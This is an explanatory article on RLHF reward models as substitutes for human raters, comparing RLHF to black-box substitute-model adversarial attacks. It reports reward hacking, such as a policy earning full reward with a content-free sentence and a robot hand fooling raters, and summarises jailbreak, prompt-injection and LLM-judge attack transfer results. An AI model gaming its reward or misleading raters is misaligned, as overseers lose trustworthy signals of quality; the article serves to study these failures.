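# Reward models as stand-ins for human raters, and whether the outputs that fool them also fool people

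## What does a model in RLHF training actually optimise, and what counts as an exploit?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce outputs that score highly on a reward model, which predicts human judgments. It suits tasks such as summarising a post or giving advice, where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers fit the reward model to a limited set of choices made by human raters, then use it instead of the raters to score the outputs of the language model being trained, called the policy. The raters read only a small share of what the policy then writes.

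RLHF resembles an attack known to security researchers. An attacker who cannot look inside a machine-learning system can collect its answers, train a substitute model on them, search for inputs that fool the substitute, and then try those inputs on the original system. In RLHF, the raters correspond to the original system and the reward model to the substitute. Developers do not normally intend to fool the raters, but training does search for outputs that score well with a model built from the raters' answers. Experiments are needed to determine whether such outputs also fool the raters or only exploit quirks of the reward model.

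### From human choices to a reward

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) is an early, well-documented example of these steps. The researchers wanted a model that writes short summaries of Reddit posts. They started with a language model they had already fine-tuned on summaries by the posts' own authors. They drew pairs of summaries from this model and other sources and asked paid labellers which was better. Their public dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons.

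Next they trained the reward model. It was a copy of the fine-tuned language model with one extra layer, which turns a post and a summary into a single number, r. The number gets its meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired contests, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(raters prefer A to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

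Equal scores give a probability of one half. Training adjusts the scores so that the choices the raters really made come out as probable, and for each comparison it tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 2.0 and summary B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a rater picks A is about 0.82. If the rater picked A, the loss is 0.20 and the scores barely change. If the rater picked B, the loss is 1.70 and the correction to the gap between the scores is about four and a half times as strong.

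The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the scores have no natural zero. A score is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a public reward model over several datasets of human preferences. The answers that raters had chosen averaged −4.23 in one dataset, while rejected answers averaged 12.08 in another.

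The gap between two answers' reward scores reflects how many raters prefer one answer over the other, not how strongly they prefer it. With enough labels and a flexible enough reward model, the gap approaches the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first answer. If 95 of 100 raters mildly prefer the tidier of two layouts, the gap is log(95/5), or about 2.9. If 75 of 100 strongly prefer the answer without a factual mistake, and the other 25 missed the mistake or did not mind it, the gap is only log(75/25), or about 1.1. A weak preference that nearly all raters share can therefore produce a larger gap than a strong preference that fewer raters act on.

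### Searching for high scores

Once the reward model is fixed, the raters are no longer involved. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO and gave one reward for each finished summary. Many recent projects use GRPO, which draws several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average. Best-of-n is a simpler method that leaves the weights unchanged. The developer draws n outputs and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Both approaches search for outputs that the reward model scores highly, but they differ in how much computation they need and how far they can shift the model's outputs.

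In practice the reward usually has a second part. Stiennon and colleagues gave a summary y of a post x the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, π₀(y|x) is the probability under the model it started from, and β sets the strength of the correction. This KL penalty lowers the reward for outputs that the policy has made much more probable than the starting model did, which keeps its writing varied and close to the kind of text the reward model learned from. Some developers do without it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, left it out by default because they did not see it improve performance.

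A model in RLHF training optimises the reward model's score, minus any penalties the developer adds. Raters' approval and the quality of the summary affect this objective only through labels that people gave earlier. Training this way can still work well. In tests by Stiennon and colleagues, human judges preferred the summaries of their smaller RLHF-trained model to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only had supervised training.

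Reward models replace human raters mainly because of the number of scores that training requires. In the final stage of their training, Chang and colleagues drew 5 answers to each of 768 prompts, which makes 3,840 scores per batch. They released the checkpoint from iteration 29. If each iteration used one full batch, the reward model had by then produced about 111,000 scores, and the team collected no new human labels. At three minutes a judgment, people would have needed about 5,600 hours, and training would have had to wait for them. Every trial run would also have needed new judgments, since each run produces new text. Larger experiments require even more scores. Liu and colleagues trained policies for up to 1,200 steps with a batch size of 1,024, which comes to more than a million.

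Developers can ask raters to compare samples from the improved policy, then refit the reward model with the new comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues describe their steps as such a cycle. Between refits, though, the policy may change a great deal while the reward model stays fixed.

### Three scores and three kinds of exploit

Any output, then, has three scores that can come apart. Its true quality is how good it is by the standard the developer cares about, for instance whether a program works or a claim is correct. The raters' score is what people give it under the conditions in which they judge. The reward model's score is a prediction of the raters' score. (Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish the same three.)

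True quality is the hardest of these to define. It is clear enough for a sorting program, but a poem may have no standard of quality apart from what readers think. For summaries of posts, Stiennon and colleagues took as the standard their own judgment of how faithfully a summary conveys the post to somebody who reads only the summary. Their labellers agreed with them on 77% of a sample of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%, so on average the labellers were about as good a guide to the standard as the people who set it. In an earlier project, labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Even good average agreement is only limited reassurance, because an optimiser does not sample outputs evenly but moves towards those that score highest, including any on which the raters or the reward model are wrong.

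An exploit is a feature or output that a judge scores above its true quality. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the subject, express the problem as one gap between the true objective and the reward used in training. To find out whether people are fooled as well, one has to split that gap in two:

reward model's score − true quality = (reward model's score − raters' score) + (raters' score − true quality)

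The first bracket is the reward model's error in predicting the raters' scores, and the second is the raters' error in judging quality. Four answers to one factual question show how these errors can combine. The numbers are invented, and all three scores share a scale from 0 to 100, which real reward models do not provide.

| Answer | True quality | Raters' score | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
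| Correct, in one plain paragraph | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong, with a confident citation of a source that does not exist | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Correct, but without any punctuation | 50 | 40 | 85 |
| Correct, but broken up into a needless bulleted list | 65 | 72 | 90 |

The false citation is a shared exploit because it fools both the reward model and the raters. A hurried rater sees a title and a year, assumes the claim is well supported and approves it. The reward model has learned from many such approvals and predicts this one correctly. All 60 points of excess come from the raters' mistake. In the terminology of adversarial attacks, the exploit transfers from the substitute (the reward model) to the target (the raters).

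The unpunctuated answer is a reward-model artifact, an exploit that fools the reward model but not raters. People find unpunctuated text tiresome to read, but if hardly any of the labelled pairs contained it, training did not constrain its score, which could be anything. In this case, the reward model scores the answer 45 points higher than raters would. Wang and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which strong optimisation pushes a policy into regions that the reward model's training data barely covered, where the reward model's scores stop tracking quality.

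Raters and the reward model both overrate the bulleted list, but the raters contribute 7 points of the excess and the reward model another 18. Perhaps raters slightly like the tidy look, or the better answers in the labelled pairs happened to contain lists more often. Either way, this is an amplified preference, because the reward model has picked up a real regularity and given it too much weight. In their survey, Wang and colleagues count formatting tricks of this sort, along with wordiness and flattery, among the most common forms of the problem.

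A developer who applied best-of-n to these four answers would select the bulleted list. The plain correct answer would rank last, even though its true quality is the highest of the four.

Which of the three kinds a behaviour belongs to depends on the circumstances. A citation that fools both the reward model and hurried labellers is a shared exploit, but it becomes a reward-model artifact when raters have ten minutes and a search engine, because they will look it up. Whether an output fools people therefore depends on which people rate it and under what conditions. An amplified preference can also change kind as it becomes more frequent. A reader may like one list but find a list in every reply annoying, and at that point only the reward model still scores the lists highly.

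The loss function treats the rater's choice as the right answer and has no term for true quality. A reward model that predicted its raters perfectly would therefore, by definition, have no artifacts, but it would still reproduce all their mistakes.

### Where developers use reward models in 2026

Developers now use two other sources of reward alongside learned reward models. Automatic checks run a program against tests or compare a final answer with the known solution. LLM judges are language models prompted to grade outputs, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. *Rufus-Air*, a training recipe that a team at Amazon published in September 2026, uses all three sources. After supervised fine-tuning, it has six stages of reinforcement learning that rely on checks, tests and LLM judges, then a final stage of RLHF against a learned reward model for the open-ended quality that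 no check can measure. Chang and colleagues put RLHF last because a learned reward is especially easy to game, and this order shortens the time the policy spends optimising against it.

Because the reward model could not reliably assess answers to prompts with complex constraints, they also limited this stage to 75,815 simpler conversational prompts and added a penalty for long answers. The trained model's win rate on a creative writing benchmark rose from 38.6% to 53.0% over this stage. An LLM judge decided those wins, so the increase does not show what people would have thought of the new answers.

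Other developers assign rewards differently. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rule-based rewards, reward models that score the finished response, and generative reward models, which are language models that produce an evaluation. It describes the scoring models as steady and efficient but more open to exploitation, and the generative models as harder to exploit but noisier. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops conventional scalar reward models. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy network itself acts as the judge, using rubrics and, according to the report, a minimal set of human annotations. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses checkers and verifiers where it can and, for everything else, a generative reward model that compares each response with a fixed reference. That reward model also learns from pairs of answers, with a loss much like the Bradley-Terry one.

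Closed laboratories disclose less. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning", which is consistent with using a learned reward model but doesn't prove that Anthropic used one.

Switching from scalar to generative reward models does not alone remove the human raters. *RRC* (2026) trained both types on the same set of about 40,000 labelled preferences, and a generative model fitted to human choices is as much a stand-in for people as a scalar one. Replacing human labels with synthetic ones is a bigger change. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trains its reward model on synthetic judgments. Liu and colleagues call training with human or AI feedback the predominant method wherever correctness cannot be checked directly, and they took all the preference labels in their own experiment from another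 language model. A reward model trained this way imitates another model, whose judgments may differ from people's, so an exploit that fools it is weaker evidence that people would be fooled too.

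## How does an attack on a substitute model reach a target it cannot inspect?

An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for people to notice, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. For instance, a neural network may classify an altered photograph of a stop sign as a yield sign, though a person still sees a stop sign. Attackers who have the model's weights can compute such a change from its gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the model's error. In a black-box attack, they don't have the weights and can only submit inputs and read the answers. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) instead computed the changes on a substitute model.

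### Building the substitute and attacking it

Their first target was a neural network that reads handwritten digits. They had trained it through the online service of a company called MetaMind, which kept the architecture and weights hidden and returned a single label, 0 to 9, for each image. The attack has six steps:

1. Collect a small seed set of typical inputs. In one run the researchers took 150 images from a public test set, and in another they drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad.
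2. Send each image to the target and record the label. A wrong label is as useful as a right one, because the aim is to imitate the target.
3. Train a substitute model on the images and labels.
4. Make new images by moving each existing one in a direction in which the substitute's output changes fast.
5. Have the target label the new images, retrain the substitute on the enlarged set, and return to step 4 for several rounds.
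6. Compute adversarial examples on the finished substitute and send them to the target.

The fourth step keeps the number of queries manageable. When the researchers used random noise to choose their queries, the substitutes failed to learn. Their alternative, Jacobian-based augmentation, takes its name from the Jacobian, the table of derivatives that relates each output of a model to each input value. For an image x to which the target has assigned the label y, the new image is

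x_new = x + λ · sign(∂F_y(x)/∂x)

where F_y is the substitute's score for y. With λ = 0.1, each pixel that affects the score becomes lighter or darker by a tenth of the full range, whichever raises it. The substitute needs more labels where its output changes quickly, since that is where a small error in the imitation matters most. Each round doubles the set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

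For the last step they mainly used the fast gradient sign method, which has a similar form:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ cost(F, x, y))

Here the change raises the substitute's error on the correct label, and ε limits how much any pixel's value may change. The results below use ε = 0.3, which visibly alters the digits but leaves them readable. The Amazon and Google targets were also digit classifiers, which the researchers had trained through those companies' services. The paper gives 6,400 labels for the trackpad run, and the same doubling gives 9,600 for the run with 150 images.

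| Target | Substitute | Labels requested | Altered images misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind, public seed images | Neural network | 9,600 | 84.24% |
| MetaMind, trackpad digits | Neural network | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% |
| Google | Logistic regression | 800 | 88.94% |

These rates include images that the targets would have misclassified anyway, but those make up only about 5% of images at MetaMind and 8% at each of the other two.

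A substitute does not have to be good at the task, as long as small changes to an input push its output in roughly the same direction as the target's. The two substitutes that the researchers used against MetaMind classified 81.20% and 67.00% of ordinary test images of digits correctly, compared with 94.97% for the target. In a test on traffic signs, examples from a substitute with 60.12% accuracy transferred as well as or better than those from substitutes with 71.42%.

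In all of these experiments, people supplied the standard of correctness and were not the target. An altered 3 counts as a 3 because people still read it as one.

### Why the same change misleads both models

Papernot and colleagues expected attacks on the substitute to transfer to the target because the substitute learns similar decision boundaries, where a small change in the input changes the label. To check this, they compared the signs of the two models' gradients, pixel by pixel, over many images. If the models were unrelated, the signs would agree about half the time. A chi-square test rejected independence for every substitute they tested, with scores between 61,403 and 88,813, compared with 596 for a pair of random sign matrices. The agreement was strongest in the middle of the image, where the digits are, and grew over the rounds of training.

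Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned this intuition into a formula. Suppose an attacker may move an input by a distance of at most ε and moves it straight along the substitute's gradient. To a first approximation, the target's loss rises by

rise = ε · ‖∇ℓ‖ · cos θ

where ‖∇ℓ‖ is the size of the target's own gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. The first quantity depends on the target alone: a model whose output reacts sharply to small changes is easier to attack from any substitute. The cosine gives the share of the possible damage that the attacker achieves without access to the target. If the gradients point the same way, the substitute is as good as the real thing. If they are at right angles, the attack does nothing.

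The formula assumes that the attacker follows one gradient, but a search over many steps can also go wrong by climbing a peak that exists only in that substitute. Demontis and colleagues measured this risk by retraining substitutes on fresh samples of data and recording how much the loss at a given point varied. They compared simpler and more complex versions of the same kinds of model, on handwritten digits and Android malware. The simpler versions, which they had regularised more strongly (penalised more for fitting fine detail), varied less and were on average better substitutes. The logistic regressions that worked on Amazon and Google fit this pattern, although Amazon's documentation suggests that its model was the same type as the substitute.

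Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that independently trained models have similar gradients because of the data they learn from. Real pictures contain faint patterns, called non-robust features, that predict the right label but that a tiny change can reverse. People do not perceive these patterns, but training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor an ear or a tail over an invisible pattern that predicts "cat" equally well. Two models trained on similar pictures are likely to learn the same patterns, and an attacker who reverses a shared pattern misleads both.

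The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tests whether the patterns that adversarial changes exploit predict the labels of real pictures. The researchers altered each training picture very slightly, so that an existing classifier assigned it to a different class, and then labelled it with that wrong class. To a person, the whole set looks mislabelled. They trained a new classifier on this set and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures. With wrong classes chosen at random, it got 63.3% right on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, they gave all the pictures in a class the same wrong label, so that everything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer, and the new classifier still got 43.7%. It could only have learned this from the tiny alterations, so the patterns in them must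 also occur in real pictures and predict their labels.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on such a set. The architectures that learned most from it also misclassified adversarial examples built on the original model most often, as one would expect if shared patterns cause transfer. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that do not transfer, and nobody could train a good classifier on those. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features (2023)* goes further and questions whether non-robust features are useful at all. Still, the difference between exploiting a pattern in the data and exploiting a flaw in one model helps explain why some attacks transfer and others do not.

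### An example with two features

Suppose a mail service runs a spam filter that outsiders cannot inspect. The service delivers a message if the filter scores it above zero. The score depends on w, how much the wording resembles ordinary business mail, and f, how closely the footer follows a certain template. An attacker has trained a substitute model on a few hundred of the filter's decisions.

target score = w + 0.1f

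substitute score = w + 2f

Both filters have learned to associate businesslike wording with legitimate mail. This feature is predictive, but it is fragile because a fraudster can add such wording to any message without making it honest. By contrast, the substitute gives the footer twenty times the weight it has in the target, because nearly all the messages with this footer in the attacker's small sample happened to get through.

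The attacker's message starts at w = −0.6 and f = 0, and both filters block it. The attacker can move it a total distance of 1.

| Change | Substitute score | Target score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| Wording only (w + 1) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Footer only (f + 1) | 1.40 | −0.50 |
| Steepest direction on the substitute (w + 0.45, f + 0.89) | 1.64 | −0.06 |

Only the change in wording transfers to the target, even though, of the options that fool the substitute, it has the lowest score there. An attacker who maximises the substitute's score would choose the last row, spend most of the effort on the footer and see the message blocked. The formula from Demontis and colleagues gives the same answer. The change in the last row raises the target's score by 0.54, while an attacker with full access could have raised it by 1.00. The ratio, about 0.53, is the cosine of the angle between the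 two gradients, (1, 2) and (1, 0.1).

### Where transfer fails

Not every pair of models has transfer rates as high as those in the 2016 attack. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) tested five types of classifier against one another on the same digits. Decision trees misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the adversarial examples, depending on the type of model the examples came from. For neural networks, the range was 0.82% to 38.27%. Part of the spread arose because the changes to the images computed on decision trees were much smaller than the rest. But even among neural networks that differed only in which part of the data they were trained on, the lowest transfer rate was 49%.

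Training the target on adversarial examples can also protect it. In their paper on MetaMind, Papernot and colleagues trained a target of their own on such examples along with ordinary images. When the changes to the training images were as large as those in the attack, the target misclassified only 1.31% of the examples they computed on a substitute, while the substitute misclassified 93.55%. When the changes in training were half that size, the target misclassified 38.54%. A different defence, which only flattened the target's gradient around its training images, stopped attackers who computed changes directly on the target. It did not stop the substitute attack, because the substitute still had a usable gradient.

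An attack on a model's internal numbers can fail to transfer even to a model that gives the same output for every input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a network that converts an input x into a list of internal numbers φ(x) and outputs w · φ(x). A second network uses the internal numbers Q⁻¹φ(x) and the weights Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The Qs cancel, so both networks compute the same function, and any change to the input has the same effect on both. But if the attacker adds a vector δ to the internal numbers, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the strongest attack on the first network has, on average, an effect about 1% as large on the second, and half the time that effect has the opposite sign.

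Experiments on real models fit the proof. Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that enter a language model directly in place of words, and these almost never worked on another model. Attacks written as ordinary text did better. The researchers computed text attacks on pairs of models that accept both images and text, then tried them on 14 others. Some of the 14 complied with every harmful request in the test and some with none, and models built on the same underlying language model tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks. A text attack can therefore be given to any model that reads text, but its effect depends on what that model has learned.

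### Transfer between language models

Most attacks on language models try to get past a refusal rather than change a label. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Recent tests on closed models have had very mixed results. *JailBound (2026)* optimised jailbreaks on an open Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and tried them unchanged on other models. They worked on several open models from other families, but succeeded only 20.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A hosted model may sit behind separate filters, so we cannot infer from a low success rate how much the model itself differs from the substitute.

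Another test found almost no transfer. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models (2026)* computed attack images on a model with 7 billion parameters. The success rate on GPT-5 went from 24% without an image to 26% with one, and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 it fell from 30% to 20%. The paper attributes the poor transfer to the targets being at least ten times as large as the substitute.

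Size cannot be the whole explanation, because Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, succeeded using three openly available image encoders far smaller than their targets. They altered pictures so that a model would describe a different scene they had chosen, and this worked 77.1% of the time on average across ten frontier models. Their goal was different, though, because changing what a model reports in a picture does not require overcoming its training to refuse.

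Attacks also tend to transfer better when they were developed on a more robust model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people hid instructions in emails, web pages and files that an AI agent would read. The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models in the competition and two more. The 44 attacks that had beaten the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only 44 attacks had beaten Opus 4.5, however, and contestants could reuse on one model what had already worked on another, which inflates transfer. But *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language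 Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) found the same asymmetry in suffixes optimised by a program rather than written by contestants. Suffixes optimised on Llama 3.2 transferred to the less resistant Qwen 2.5 better than suffixes optimised on Qwen 2.5 transferred to Llama 3.2. An attack that beats a weak model may rely on a trick that stronger models have learned to resist.

Attacks on LLM judges are closer to attacks on reward models, because the attacker wants a high grade. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge (2026)*, a review, describes JudgeDeceiver, an attack that used text optimised on an open model with 8 billion parameters. It succeeded against Claude 3 Sonnet 88% of the time and against GPT-4 79% of the time. The review also reports that strings of gibberish computed from one judge's gradients failed on every other judge. *AdvJudge-Zero (2025)* found strings that won passing verdicts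 from open LLM judges and also worked on a scalar reward model with 70 billion parameters, so an exploit can transfer from one kind of automatic grader to another.

*Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning (2025)* comes closest to RLHF in its method. It used reinforcement learning to train a model to write preambles, short texts that steer how another model answers, with one LLM judge's scores as the reward. Three other judges all scored the resulting answers higher than answers from any rival method. Unlike the gibberish strings, these answers were hard to identify as the result of an attack. However, all the judges were language models rather than people.

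### What predicts transfer

An attack is most likely to transfer to the target when the substitute and target models learned from similar data and rely on similar features, and when the attack does not depend on quirks of one substitute.

The substitute and the target need not be trained on the same data. Demontis and colleagues trained them on separate images from the same collection and used no labels from the target. Attacks transferred about as well when the substitute had only a fifth of the available data. Labels from the target can still help when the models start out very different. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) showed this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using an updated version of the 2016 method. They trained a model from one family to imitate the answers of a model from another family to 52,000 harmless instructions. Jailbreaks developed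 on the imitator then worked better on the original in all three pairs they tried, although the imitator had never been trained on the original's answers to harmful requests.

Angell and colleagues also compared 20 open language models to find out how much shared features matter. They called two models similar if both placed the same harmless prompts close together in their internal representations. They then ran 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. The more a jailbreak succeeded on one model, the more likely it was to succeed on another, and this relation was stronger between similar models. Some dissimilar pairs also shared many weaknesses, but no highly similar pair had low transfer. The imitation training had raised this similarity as well, in one pair from 0.28 to 0.42 on a scale where 1 means that each prompt has the same nearest neighbours in both models. Similarity in meaning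 between requests is a much weaker predictor of transfer. When Ball and colleagues moved a suffix from one harmful request to another on the same model, it explained less than 5% of the variation in success. How far the suffix shifted the model's internal state away from refusal was a better predictor.

Similar features may also explain why Nie and colleagues succeeded where earlier image attacks failed. Gupta and colleagues found that image attacks can transfer when the models' internal representations line up closely, and Nie and colleagues found such a resemblance between their encoders and two open target models. The resemblance was strongest before the encoders' final layer, where earlier methods had concentrated. Two of those methods, using the same three encoders, reached only 36.2% and 44.0% on the ten frontier models. The new method reached 77.1% by favouring changes that had a consistent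 effect across several late layers and all three encoders over changes that scored very well on one of them.

Using more substitutes helps only if they differ. Gupta and colleagues optimised attacks on up to seven image classifiers at once that differed only in their random starting weights, and the attacks transferred no better. Such similar models can share the same mistake, so an attack that fools all seven may still depend on that mistake. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors (2026)* instead added language models that split text into different units, and success on GPT-4 rose from 12.2% to 22.0%.

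## How well does RLHF fit the description of a substitute-model attack?

The steps of RLHF resemble those of the attack on MetaMind closely enough to set them side by side.

| Part | Substitute-model attack | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Original judge | Target classifier | Raters |
| What the judge provides | A label for each query | A choice between two outputs |
| Imitation of the judge | Substitute model | Reward model |
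| Search | Computing inputs that fool the substitute | Training the policy, or best-of-n |
| Further labels | The target labels new inputs | Raters compare outputs from the updated policy |
| Final test | The altered inputs go to the target | Raters and users read the policy's outputs |

RLHF and substitute-model attacks both optimise only against an imitation of the target. In RLHF the imitation is the reward model, so, as Wen and colleagues point out, an exploit fools people only if it generalises beyond that model.

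RLHF and substitute-model attacks differ more in how they search. An attacker with a substitute model usually follows its gradient, while reinforcement learning needs only the reward model's scores. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes reinforcement learning as a black-box method. Reinforcement learning also changes the policy's weights rather than one input, so a trick that earns reward on a few prompts can spread to the policy's answers to many others.

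RLHF also differs in when further labels are collected. Papernot and colleagues collected theirs before computing any adversarial examples. In RLHF, raters label the updated policy's outputs after a search, so they may see the exploits it found and mark them down.

### Where the match breaks down

Ordinary RLHF can produce exploits that fool the raters, even though nobody running it intends to fool them. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2023 survey, describes a robotic hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight instead of towards the object, because the raters saw only flat images and could not tell the difference.

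Tiwari and colleagues compared a deliberate attack with ordinary training on the same reward model. They used process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. One of these models, from the Qwen family, gives a solution the score of its worst step. The deliberate attack inserted up to 100 optimised tokens (words or pieces of words) before flawed solutions, but it failed to raise the reward, which fell from 0.658 to 0.437 with 100 tokens. The researchers then trained a small language model against the same reward model in the usual way. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy dropped to 0%. The language model had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step, which contained no wrong step because it made no mathematical claims.

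So ordinary training produced an exploit, which a deliberate attack had failed to do. The exploit probably fools only the reward model, since a person would be unlikely to accept that sentence as a solution, but the experiment had no human raters to test this.

The deliberate attack was at a disadvantage because it had to leave the flawed solution in place, while the policy could write anything. Attacks on images are similarly limited to changes within a bound ε, which keeps the correct label the same. A policy's answer has no original version to stay close to. The KL penalty limits how far the policy's probabilities move from the starting model's, but the policy can still switch from a right answer to a wrong one that was also probable under the starting model.

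Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, avoid this problem by starting from pairs of responses whose ranking is already known. They edit the rejected response by swapping characters, words or tokens, for up to 512 steps, and count the attack as a success if the edited response outscores the chosen one. In another test they insert an unrelated sentence into the chosen response and count any increase in its score as a success. Both tests assume that the edits do not improve the text. This is reasonable for unrelated sentences, but a policy writes whole new answers, which may well be better.

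This possibility of real improvement is a larger difference from the image attack, where any change from a right answer is a mistake by the target. In RLHF, raters may approve of an output more because it is more useful, as seems to have happened with the summaries in Stiennon and colleagues' study. A rise in approval is therefore not by itself evidence that anyone was fooled.

The two are hard to separate even in a reward model's scores. Tiwari and colleagues trained a policy against a second process reward model, from the Skywork family, which raised the average reward on new problems from 0.246 to 0.641. When they had the solutions rephrased without changing the mathematics, the reward fell to 0.472. By this measure, 43% of the gain came from style. The other 57% can't be counted as better reasoning, because accuracy against the known answers never got above about 4% during training. The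 rephrasing test alone could not have shown this.

Many RLHF tasks have no known answers, so developers judge the finished policy by asking people which outputs they prefer. Human approval is therefore both the target's output and the measure of success. In the attack on MetaMind, people supplied the standard but were not the target. To show that raters have been fooled, a researcher needs some other standard, such as a hidden answer key or the judgment of experts with more time.

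AI researcher Scott Emmons explains a formal version of this idea in a podcast interview, AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024). One of the two conditions in his definition of "deceptive inflation" is that people overestimate what is happening by more than they would under the policy that is best by their actual preferences. The definition makes this comparison because people would misjudge some of what even the best policy does, and it would be odd to call that deception. Applying the definition requires knowing what really happened.

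Raters also judge differently from a reward model. In the image attack, the substitute and the target each computed a fixed function of the same pixels. Raters get tired, look things up and notice when ten answers in a row begin the same way, while a reward model normally scores each answer alone. Raters also disagree with one another and with researchers. The *Open Problems* survey cites agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three RLHF projects, between labellers or between labellers and researchers. The target is therefore a population, and an exploit may fool some of its members and annoy the rest. Nobody can compute a rater's gradient, so the formula from Demontis and colleagues can't be used to predict how well an exploit will transfer to people, and finding out requires showing them the outputs.

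Finally, an attack looks for inputs that a judge overrates, but RLHF can also go wrong because raters underrate something, even if no output fools them into approving it. In an example from the *Open Problems* survey, action A is worth 1, and raters always see this. Action B is worth 10, but raters recognize its value in only 40% of cases and put it at 0 in the other 60%. They therefore choose A in 60% of comparisons. A reward model that predicts their choices well will also prefer A, and the policy will learn to avoid B.

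### What the attacker and the developer want

An attacker succeeds when adversarial examples that fool the substitute model also fool the target. An RLHF developer wants human raters to agree with the reward model about good outputs, but counts it as a failure if outputs that exploit the reward model fool the raters too.

| High-scoring output | Raters' reaction | For an attacker | For a developer |
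|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer | Approve | No use | Success |
| Shared exploit | Approve | Success | Damage that ratings conceal |
| Reward-model artifact | Reject | Failed attempt | Fault that ratings reveal |

RLHF relies on transfer, meaning that raters usually like the outputs the reward model scores highly. But the reward model also reproduces raters' mistakes, so the same similarity that makes good answers transfer also makes outputs that exploit those mistakes transfer. An attacker can try to increase transfer for all outputs, while a developer has to increase it only for good answers, which requires some information about quality that the raters' choices do not contain.

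An exploit that fools the reward model but not people is wasted effort for an attacker, but it helps the developer find a fault in the reward model. Wen and colleagues consider such exploits less harmful because people who recognise a bad output can reject it.

A developer cannot tell from ratings alone whether a policy has become more accurate or only more convincing. Suppose two training runs both raise the share of answers that raters approve from 60% to 75%. The share of correct answers rises from 55% to 70% in the first run but stays at 55% in the second. Only someone who checks the answers will discover that the second policy is no more accurate than before.

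### Is the policy attacking the reward model?

Adam Gleave and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, argue in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that training pushes a policy to exploit whatever system oversees it. They distinguish a main system, which acts in the world, from helper systems, such as reward models, which train or check it. The risk depends on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. They give RLHF admittedly subjective ratings of medium ability and high incentive, which make the overall risk high. Imitation learning has a low incentive because the main system only has to match demonstrations and has no score to increase.

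They start from the claim that a moderately resourced adversary can exploit any current machine-learning system that does a non-trivial task. A helper that provides the training signal is especially exposed, because training optimizes for a higher score from it. The "adversary" need not scheme and may be "a relatively stupid optimization process like SGD" (stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to adjust a network's weights).

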